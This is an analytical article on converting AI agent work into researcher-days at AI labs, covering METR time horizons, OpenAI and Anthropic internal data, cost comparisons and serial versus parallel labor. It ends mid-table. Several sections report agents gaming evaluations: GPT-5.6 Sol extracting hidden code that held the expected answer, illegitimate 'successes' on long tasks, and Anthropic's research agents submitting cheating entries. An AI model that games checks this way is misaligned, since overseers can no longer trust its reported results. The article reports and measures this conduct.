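Estimates also depend on who would do the task. The engineer who wrote a program might fix it in ten minutes, while a new colleague might need a day. A count of replaced labor should use the time of whoever would have done the task without the agent. If the invented laboratory's tasks take that person 1.6 hours instead of 2, the agents save 426 hours, and the result falls from 71 researcher-days to 53.

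For tasks with a graded score, METR's review offers an alternative to calling each result usable or unusable, which is to credit the agent with the time a person would need to reach the same score. Suppose a researcher wants a program to run 20% faster, which would take her ten hours, and the agent makes it 10% faster, which would take her three. The agent is credited with three hours under this method and none under a pass-or-fail rule. The graded method gives fairer credit for partial success, but it requires knowing how a person's score rises over time.

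### Success rates and task length

An average success rate can overstate the usable work if agents fail more often on long tasks. The invented laboratory's 600 tasks could consist of 480 half-hour tasks and 120 eight-hour tasks, which still average two hours. If the agents succeed on 65% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, they complete 360 tasks, or 60%, as before. But the usable work is now only 312 × 0.5 + 48 × 8 = 540 hours. After supervision, 390 hours remain, or 49 researcher-days instead of 71. A laboratory should therefore weight its success rate by human task time, since one failed eight-hour task loses as much work as sixteen failed half-hour tasks.

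METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. One reason is that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR summarizes the relationship as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human completion time. One can write the curve as

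p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H₅₀)ᵏ),

where t is the human task time, H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success, but only about 1.5 hours for 80%. These two values imply that k is 2/3, and the curve then gives the longest task for any success rate a laboratory demands:

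| Success rate demanded | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |

So the same models can take over a day and a half of someone's work or less than half an hour of it, depending on how many failures the laboratory can tolerate. If a program can check the results automatically, a 50% success rate may be enough, because the laboratory can discard the failures. If an error would ruin a large training run, even 95% may be too low.

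The last two rows are extrapolations. METR publishes no horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on performance on very hard tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on those tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

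The choice of success rate can also change how fast models appear to improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so a laboratory that needed 80% reliability could have given it tasks almost no longer than before.

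### METR's longest measurements

METR's higher values are much less certain. The 12-hour horizon has a range of 5 to 61 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that measurements in this range are unstable because just five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June, range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, and it does not consider any of them reliable.

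The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is very wide because the fitted curve depends heavily on whether runs in which the model cheated count as successes or failures. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A count of replaced labor should treat such runs as failures, because a researcher who asked for a solution did not get one.

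METR's November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is meant to extend the range. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tests should make the high values less erratic, but a horizon still won't equal the number of working hours that agents can replace. Lee points out that test tasks are well defined and self-contained, whereas in real workplaces goals change during a project and people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

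### OpenAI's results on real tasks

OpenAI's September post covers tasks that its researchers gave to agents. OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI system, to judge whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across several of these groups. The post gives the rates only in a chart.

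OpenAI estimates in the November update that, from March to October, the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If the invented laboratory's agents succeeded on 46% of their two-hour tasks, they would save 402 human hours a day, or about 50 researcher-days.

These rates are far below what METR's tests would suggest. The curve with a 12-hour horizon predicts 72% success on three-hour tasks and 61% on six-hour tasks, while OpenAI measured 23% and 13% in March, around the same time. If the typical task lengths are three and six hours, a curve of the same form through OpenAI's two March figures has a 50% horizon of only 54 minutes. The horizon rises to about 2.4 hours by October. These estimates are rough, because a two-parameter curve fits any two points exactly.

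The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tests, since OpenAI was using its own models and counted only unaided success. But one would expect a large gap. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predict. The curves through OpenAI's figures also show slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising from 13 minutes in March to 17 in October, although both values lie well outside the range of the data.

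OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks in October, because a system "can" do a task if it sometimes succeeds, perhaps with help. Converting its work into researcher-days requires knowing how often it succeeds.

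### What OpenAI's success rates leave out

The September analysis covered only tasks for which OpenAI could find evidence of whether they had succeeded, and it excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain. The chart of success over time also leaves out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

Excluding uncertain outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, the classifier can label 600, and 360 of those succeed. The published rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. It is probably below 60%, because agents tend to be better at tasks with clear outcomes. The minimum of 50 sessions removes noisy points, but it may also remove the earliest attempts at long tasks, when few researchers were willing to delegate them.

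The mix of tasks matters too, since success varies widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

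If half of a laboratory's tasks are monitoring and half are inference code, its overall success rate at these levels is 52%. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 65.5%, even though the agents have not improved at anything. OpenAI acknowledges that part of its gain since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes could also lower the measured rate, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

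### Interventions

OpenAI's September post also reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The statistic covers only successful tasks, so it is not a failure rate.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours. Sixty succeed, and people intervene in 33 of those. The intervention rate among successful tasks is 55%, the failure rate is 40%, and the unaided success rate is 27%. Someone could report any of these as the headline figure for the same agents.

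An intervention rate doesn't measure how much human time the interventions took either. If each of the 33 tasks needed one minute of correction, people spent about half an hour on work that would have taken them 360 hours. If each needed an hour, they spent 33 hours, or 9% of the human time for the finished tasks. Because the rate counts tasks with "one or more" interventions, a task with a single correction counts the same as one with twenty. The rate also leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, reading results, or watching an agent that turns out not to need help.

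More intervention doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is doing poorly. A researcher may redirect it because an early result gave her a better idea. An agent that nobody interrupts may be working well, or the researcher may have forgotten about it.

Interventions also make it harder to say who did the work. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that at Anthropic, research speeds up mainly through AI assistance and much less through fully autonomous contributions. If a person and an agent take turns on a task, the agent has no separate result to mark as usable. One would instead have to compare the time the person took with the agent's help to the time she would have taken alone.

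### How much time supervision takes

The supervision term has the least published evidence. According to METR's note on time horizons, a study would have to record the time a person spends prompting, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand while an agent helps with the task. That requires logs from coding tools or recordings of people's screens.

In the hypothetical laboratory, the 15 minutes researchers spend on each task add up to 90 minutes a day per researcher. If each task takes 30 minutes of their time, the gain falls from 71 researcher-days to 53. At 72 minutes there is no gain, even though the agents still produce 360 usable results a day.

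A flat 15 minutes is also too simple, because a long task usually produces more to check and its problems can be harder to find. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complain of "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before they can use it at a larger scale. TechRadar adds that work that appears complete can need substantial correction. The formula should count such work either as unusable or as usable with a larger s, because doing both would lower the total twice for the same defect.

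Researchers may also be tempted to save supervision time by checking agents' work less. This raises the calculated savings immediately, but the harm from a missed mistake appears only when someone discovers it.

### Errors that nobody notices

The formula assigns no value to an unusable result. An undetected error is worse, because people and other agents build on it. Suppose that 10 of the invented laboratory's 360 accepted results are wrong, and each wastes three working days before someone finds the cause. The laboratory loses 240 hours of work, plus the 20 hours it had credited for the wrong results. The gain falls from 570 to 310 hours, or 39 researcher-days. About 22 such errors, in fewer than 4% of the day's 600 tasks, would reduce the gain to zero.

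Automatic checks won't catch all of these errors. Metavert reports that in METR's tests, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on review. If a laboratory's own checks were equally easy to fool, many of its most valuable results would be false. Real projects don't always contain a hidden answer to steal, but an agent can still pass a test without solving the underlying problem.

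METR's review of metrics notes that gains in reliability can be worth more when reliability is already high. Going from 95% to 100% may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% people could stop checking the agent's work. If two agents have the same success rate, one that admits when it has failed is more useful than one that hands in wrong results, because the researcher knows which tasks to do herself.

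### Which work would replace a researcher's

Laboratories do some tasks only because agents make them easy. The conversion so far has counted every usable result as if a researcher would otherwise have done the work, so it overstates the time saved. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for twelve versions of a chart when she would have drawn only one herself. The other eleven may have been several hours of work for a human, but they save her no time.

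This is why the invented laboratory's total can fall to 26 researcher-days. But additional work has some value. If the optional half of the usable work is worth a quarter of the human time it would have taken, the total is 300 hours, or 38 researcher-days. Choosing that fraction requires a judgment about research and cannot be done from logs of agent activity alone.

Agent work can also be worth more than the time it replaces. According to Infobae, an OpenAI researcher said the main idea for GPT-6.2 Astra was his own but only began to work well after the company's coding agent suggested a change. That suggestion may have replaced ten minutes of a colleague's time, or weeks of failed experiments.

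Other tasks have no exchange rate because the agents can't do them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. If the chance of success is zero, more attempts don't help. Even with a 1% chance, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one useful design only 63% of the time, and a researcher who spent 15 minutes on each would need 25 hours to review them all. The formula adds up hours from all tasks, so it can give a total of 71 researcher-days even if the agents can't do the one task holding up the project.

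### Asking the researchers

A laboratory can avoid estimating all these terms by asking its staff what the agents are worth to them. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. At that rate, six people with the agents are worth about as much as ten without them, so the agents contribute two thirds of a researcher for each remaining person.

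According to the same update, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per human workday with a five-day week. Dividing two thirds by eight gives roughly one twelfth of a researcher-day per agent-workday. The rate is about one quarter (71 ÷ 300) for the invented laboratory and one under the naive rule.

Another OpenAI poll suggests a higher value. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model together, so those 27 value the newest model at more than one engineer. The two polls may be compatible, since a researcher could value an additional engineer less than an established teammate, but they show how much the wording of a hypothetical question can matter.

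Answers about speed are even less reliable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees in informal polls at Anthropic estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because individual speedups don't carry over to the whole company. METR measured a much smaller acceleration in benchmark scores, 1.9-fold. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, it also criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. A poll can therefore catch a conversion that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the invented laboratory gained 26 researcher-days or 71.

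## Comparing agents and researchers at equal cost

A laboratory choosing between more agents and more researchers can compare what each would achieve for the same money, without converting agent-hours into researcher-hours. This works for tasks with a numerical score, such as the speed of a program. The laboratory needs one curve for agents and one for researchers, each showing how the score rises with spending. Spending should include wages, tokens and the chips that run experiments.

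As spending increases, agents' results typically improve quickly and then level off, while researchers' results improve more slowly at first but keep improving. Suppose a laboratory wants to speed up a training program. Its researchers speed it up by 1% for every $1,000 spent, while its agents quickly find the easy improvements and then stop finding new ones.

| Spending | Speedup by agents | Speedup by researchers | Human labor replaced per dollar spent on agents |
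|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2% | 0.5% | $4.00 |
| $1,000 | 3% | 1% | $3.00 |
| $4,000 | 4% | 4% | $1.00 |
| $8,000 | 4.5% | 8% | $0.56 |

The exchange rate between agent and human labor therefore depends on the budget. Running the agents twice at $500 wouldn't double the gain, because the second run would find many of the same improvements. METR explains this with an "apple-picking model", in which agents can find only some types of improvement and do well until those run out.

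METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, showed the same pattern. Agents outperformed human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had more time. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, so the point at which people overtake agents has probably moved. In a more recent test, *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains still came early and typically stopped after about nine hours, when the agents began to spend more on retries and on repeating similar experiments.

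### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed describing an agent by the point where the two curves cross. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which agents do at least as well as people with the same budget:

X = max{x : A(x) ≥ H(x)}

A(x) is the agents' score after spending x dollars, and H(x) is people's score for the same amount. The invented laboratory's agents have a horizon of $4,000.

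A laboratory may do better by spending less than that on agents. Between $1,000 and $4,000, the invented laboratory's agents gain only one more percentage point, which researchers would provide for $1,000 instead of $3,000. The laboratory does best to switch to researchers at around $1,000. By then the agents have done work for which researchers would have charged $3,000, so they have saved $2,000. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to estimate. The calculation assumes that researchers can improve the program as easily as before, even though the agents have already made the easy gains.

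Finding the horizon requires recording an agent's progress at many levels of spending and estimating what the same progress costs in human labor. METR lists several conditions for a suitable problem. Progress should be regular and cheap to verify, the problem should resemble frontier research, and data on past human effort should be available. The agents should not have trained on the problem or know later solutions, and the starting point should not already contain much work by other agents. These last conditions are hard to meet together, since a recent starting point may include agents' work and the training data may contain solutions that came after an older one.

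### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants compete to train a model to a fixed quality on eight H100 chips in the least time. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

METR estimates that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The 16 hours come from Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 10 hours per 1% across all records, which METR multiplied by 1.58 because the model's estimates for six of the records were well below those of the two contributors METR interviewed. The contributors recalled spending 142 hours on those six records, which together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%.

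The correction factor has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. METR's price also leaves out background thinking and discussion, which one contributor reported took about 500 hours for his 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took, so including it could double the price.

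METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026. The agents had 32 H100 chips and worked for up to five days. METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times because training times vary randomly.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300:

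- GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.
- Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300.

At METR's price, $10,000 of human labor would have bought a 4% speedup. The 1.5% from Opus 4.8 would have cost $3,750.

The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 was worth adopting. By that standard, the agents did work worth about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively. He would have rejected tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, because they would be too brittle to use elsewhere. He praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

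The assumed price of human labor has a strong effect on the horizon:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the price multiplies the horizon of Opus 4.8 by 120 and reverses the ranking of the two models. The speedups don't depend on the price, so they are more reliable. The $14,400 figure also exceeds what METR planned to spend on any run, so it relies on a guess about how the agent would have continued.

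METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun, where people have put in an estimated $250,000 of labor. That conclusion is fair for the models tested, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The starting point also disadvantaged the agents, because people had already spent nearly two years removing inefficiencies and at least one earlier record came from an AI system. An earlier record would have been easier to improve, but the results would have been contaminated by improvements the agents remembered. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 openly reused later improvements, so METR didn't count those runs.

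The test also compares agents working alone with people working alone. Most researchers work with agents, and a curve for people with agents could lie above both. METR has not measured such a curve, and it notes that people sometimes did worse with AI help in one of its earlier studies.

### Newer models and fresh problems

Newer tests are more favorable to agents. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. That single data point isn't enough to tell what a researcher would achieve with the agents' budget.

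Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came closer to a comparison at equal cost in *TasteVal*. They created eight new AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. The expert or model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 14% higher than the best expert on each task, on a scale that starts at a deliberately weak solution. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, including the chip and the coding agent, while an expert cost $9,123 on the same basis. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, the model consistently did better for less money. The curves therefore didn't cross within the budgets tested, which left the expenditure horizon undefined. METR notes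 that when agents are ahead everywhere, it is still useful to compare what each side pays to reach the same score.

This is consistent with the speedrun result, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and worked on fresh problems with many easy improvements left. Agents may also do well on one kind of task and badly on another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that in recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

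### Anthropic's nine agents

Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models looks like an even clearer win for agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

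The two researchers who recovered 23% spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, and they could submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked. Their 800 cumulative hours cost about $18,000, which comes to

$18,000 ÷ 800 = $22.50 per agent-hour,

or $22 in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The price includes the cost of training models, so it is higher than the price of the agents' tokens alone. It also means little for other projects, where agents may run much larger experiments or spend most of the hour waiting.

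If both researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days at METR's rate of $150 an hour, their labor cost 2 × 7 × 8 × $150 = $16,800. The agents and the researchers therefore cost similar amounts, not counting the researchers' compute. But the researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had the researchers' code and started from their result.

It is tempting to convert the agents' result into researcher-days, but there is no single right answer. The researchers needed 14 researcher-days for the first 23 percentage points. The agents recovered another 74, and the human equivalent depends on what those would have cost people:

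| Assumption about the remaining 74 points | Researcher-days replaced |
|---|---|
| Each costs as much as the first 23 did on average | 45 |
| Each costs twice as much | 90 |
| People would never have reached 97% | No finite number |

Nobody continued the human side of the experiment, so the data don't show which assumption is right. Dividing 97 by 23 and calling the agents four times as productive would also be wrong, because the scores don't measure the amount of work done.

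Anthropic also acknowledges limits to the 97% result. It deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective score. The models were small, and each training run took less than two hours. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on math problems and 47% on coding problems, but the next best method made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the noise. They say this idea had recovered 78% in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show whether the 97% method would have worked.

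The agents also tried to cheat. For example, one told the strong model to choose the most common answer to each math problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries, but the $18,000 doesn't include the cost of that work, or of building the scoring system and suggesting a starting direction for each agent. At $150 an hour, 120 hours of this work would have cost another $18,000.

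A follow-up in August was closer to real development. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to fix safety problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, they closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, while the company's own procedure closed 72% in the released model. Agents can therefore sometimes produce results that work on a large model.

### Which costs to count

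A comparison at equal cost needs a price for the agents, and outsiders usually know only the API price. The invented laboratory's agents cost $6,048 a day at API prices, while writing their text takes 120 chip-hours, which cost $360 at $3 each. The choice between these prices hardly matters here, because both are far below the $106,500 that the laboratory would pay for 71 researcher-days at its average staff cost of $1,500 a day.

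The choice matters more at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. In the survey on giving up headcount, the median answer valued each person's agents at about two thirds of a researcher. The agents are therefore worth their list price only if a researcher costs at least $3,600 a day, or $900,000 for a year of 250 working days. If researchers cost less, the agents are worth the money only if OpenAI's internal cost is below the list price. This calculation is crude because it combines two medians, one of them from a hypothetical question. The internal cost may also be too low a figure, because if OpenAI could sell the same chip time to customers, using it for research costs the company that revenue.

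Prices also change quickly. An index cited in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the company's cost of serving models by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the tested model's API costs about fivefold, without affecting its performance, through a small software change that made better use of cached input.

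Cheaper agents don't necessarily have a much longer horizon. If the invented laboratory's agent costs halved, its agents would reach a 4.5% speedup for $4,000 instead of $8,000, but the horizon would rise only from $4,000 to a little over $4,500 because the agents' curve is almost flat there. The benefit is much larger at small budgets, where a 3% speedup would cost $500 instead of $1,000. METR also cites research showing that a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance continues to require higher spending.

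Experiments can cost more than all of this. In the speedrun test, they made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to so many chips. If experiments are 80% of the bill, halving the price of tokens lowers the total by only 10%. The human price per 1% excludes experiments, but they would add little to it. One contributor spent about $3,000 on compute for 18 records, or about $170 each, while 24 hours of his time would cost $3,600.

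Expensive experiments also shrink the agents' price advantage. In TasteVal the chip cost at most $100 per attempt, so almost all of the difference between $282 and $9,123 came from labor and tokens. If the same attempts needed more compute, the costs would be as follows:

| Compute per attempt | Model's total cost | Expert's total cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $282 | $9,123 | 32 |
| $10,000 | $10,182 | $19,023 | 1.9 |
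| $100,000 | $100,182 | $109,023 | 1.1 |

With $100,000 of compute at stake, a laboratory should care much more about who chooses the better experiments than about who charges less. Opus 5.5 also did well on this measure. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the level of the comparison, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

Whether a result is worth its cost also depends on how often the laboratory can use it. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) argues that an expensive search may pay off if its result improves many later training runs, while a cheaper one may be better for a single run. If agents spend $10,000 to save 1.5% of the compute in a $100,000 training run, the laboratory loses $8,500 on the first run and breaks even on the seventh.

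### Research without a score

All of these comparisons rely on a score, and much of AI research doesn't have one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 had been 1.12 times as compute-efficient as the experts, but fell to 0.54 times without the score. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favors the experts, who could always see their scores. Still, agents plausibly lose some of their advantage when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

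The agents' solutions in TasteVal were also not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of them, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had no new components either, so the tasks may not have required any.

Agents and researchers are even harder to compare at choosing which problem to work on. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, while models helped to implement them. A laboratory could record what it paid the people who had those ideas, but it has no common scale for the value of their ideas and an agent's proposals, so it can't plot value against cost for either group.

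## Why adding agents differs from adding researchers

A correct count of the researchers that agents replace isn't enough to work out how much faster a laboratory's research goes. If the invented laboratory's agents did the work of 300 people, its research labor would be four times that of its 100 researchers alone, but it would probably not progress four times as fast. The speedup depends on whether the additional labor makes each step faster or only lets more steps run in parallel, and on whether the laboratory has enough chips to test the additional ideas.

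### Serial and parallel labor

Ryan Greenblatt separates these two kinds of speedup in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's apparent claim that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. He defines each by an imaginary trade in which the company gives up its AI systems:

- Under serial labor acceleration of X, everyone at the company works X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
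- Under parallel labor acceleration of X, the company becomes X times as large, and the new people have the same skills and knowledge as the current ones.

X is the value at which the company would be equally willing to make the trade or keep its AI. Greenblatt thinks a parallel acceleration of X is much less useful than a serial one of the same size.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a tenfold uplift at Anthropic would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, and that the company probably couldn't have achieved this however many people it hired.

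Agents can supply both serial and parallel labor. If an agent finishes an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, the researcher can take the next step the same morning, which is a serial gain. The invented laboratory's agents take four hours for tasks that a person would finish in two, so they help only by working while the researchers do something else. Concurrency measures only how much work runs in parallel, and agent-hours don't distinguish serial gains from parallel ones.

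Greenblatt also considers two measures that are easier to collect: how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and the fraction of the work that AI does. He warns that AI doing 90% of the work may be far less useful than everyone working ten times as fast. A commenter on the Redwood Research post objects that both measures ignore how AI changes what a company chooses to do. The commenter finds serial and parallel acceleration better but still imperfect, since even very fast researchers would spend more of their time on other things and so write less code by hand than ordinary researchers produce with agents.

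### Why work side by side yields less

Some steps must wait for earlier ones. Suppose a project contains 20 days of work for one person, and 5 of those days consist of steps that each depend on the result of the last. If a fraction q of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (q + (1 − q)/N).

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. Here q is 0.25, so four workers finish in 8.75 days, 2.3 times as fast as one. Even an unlimited number of workers would need 5 days. One person working at four times the speed would also finish in 5 days, and nobody would have to divide up the project.

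OpenAI lists several steps in model development: designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and integrating it into a core training run. It notes that a failure at any step can hold up the entire development loop, so it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agent use.

Workers can also duplicate each other's ideas. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each worker picks one at random. The expected number of different ideas that n workers test is

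100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

which is about 63 for 100 workers and 98 for 400. Four times the labor thus tests only 55% more ideas. Better coordination would reduce the duplication, but there would still be diminishing returns, because a sensible laboratory tries its best ideas first.

Human review sets another limit. The invented laboratory's researchers spend 150 of their 800 daily hours supervising 600 tasks. Four times as many tasks would take 600 hours, and 3,200 tasks would take all 800. Beyond that, adding agents would only lengthen the review queue unless people checked less or had other agents check the work. Well before that point, the researchers would run short of time to choose experiments.

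Finally, adding agents without adding chips leaves less chip time for each researcher's experiments. The invented laboratory uses 4,480 chip-hours a day for experiments, about 45 for each researcher. With four times the labor and the same chips, that falls to 11 per researcher or equivalent. The laboratory could run smaller experiments, whose results may not hold for large models, or test only the most promising quarter of its ideas. Choosing the best of four ideas is better than having only one, so the additional labor still helps, but much less than it would with four times the chips.

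### Copies of the same model

Agents have a further disadvantage if they are all copies of one model. Three hundred new employees bring different educations and past failures, while 300 instances share the same training, so the instances will tend to find the same ideas promising and overlook the same alternatives. In the example with 100 ideas, if all 400 instances pick from the same 20 favorites, they test at most 20 ideas.

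Shared blind spots also weaken review. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, but if two copies of a model miss the same 20%, the second review catches nothing new.

The usual reply is that a laboratory can assign each copy a different task instead of letting the copies choose, and that the copies can share their results immediately, whereas a human team may not hear about another team's failed experiment for weeks. With assigned tasks, 100 copies cover all 100 ideas, slightly more than 400 people would cover by picking at random. Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models used both methods. People suggested a starting direction for each of the nine agents, and the agents shared their findings.

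This reply is convincing for debugging, monitoring and testing known ideas. It is weaker for generating ideas, because a task list can only divide up what someone has already thought of. Sharing results can reduce variety if every copy starts refining the first method that works. A laboratory could use several different models to increase variety, but they may have been trained on much of the same text.

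### A simple production model

Greenblatt proposes a formula that combines labor and compute:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Progress is the rate at which the laboratory improves its algorithms, and research compute is mainly the chips available for experiments. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb-Douglas function.

The exponents add up to one because if everyone worked X times as fast and had X times the compute for experiments, the laboratory would do the same research in 1/X of the time. Greenblatt estimated the split between labor and compute by judgment rather than by fitting it to data. He finds 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

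The three conversions count the invented laboratory's agents as 300, 71 or 26 researchers, and the formula can show how each number would affect its pace. Adding the agents to the laboratory's 100 researchers raises its labor to 400, 171 or 126, while its chips stay the same. The middle column uses Greenblatt's preferred exponent.

| Equivalents added | Pace if the labor exponent is 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
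|---|---|---|---|
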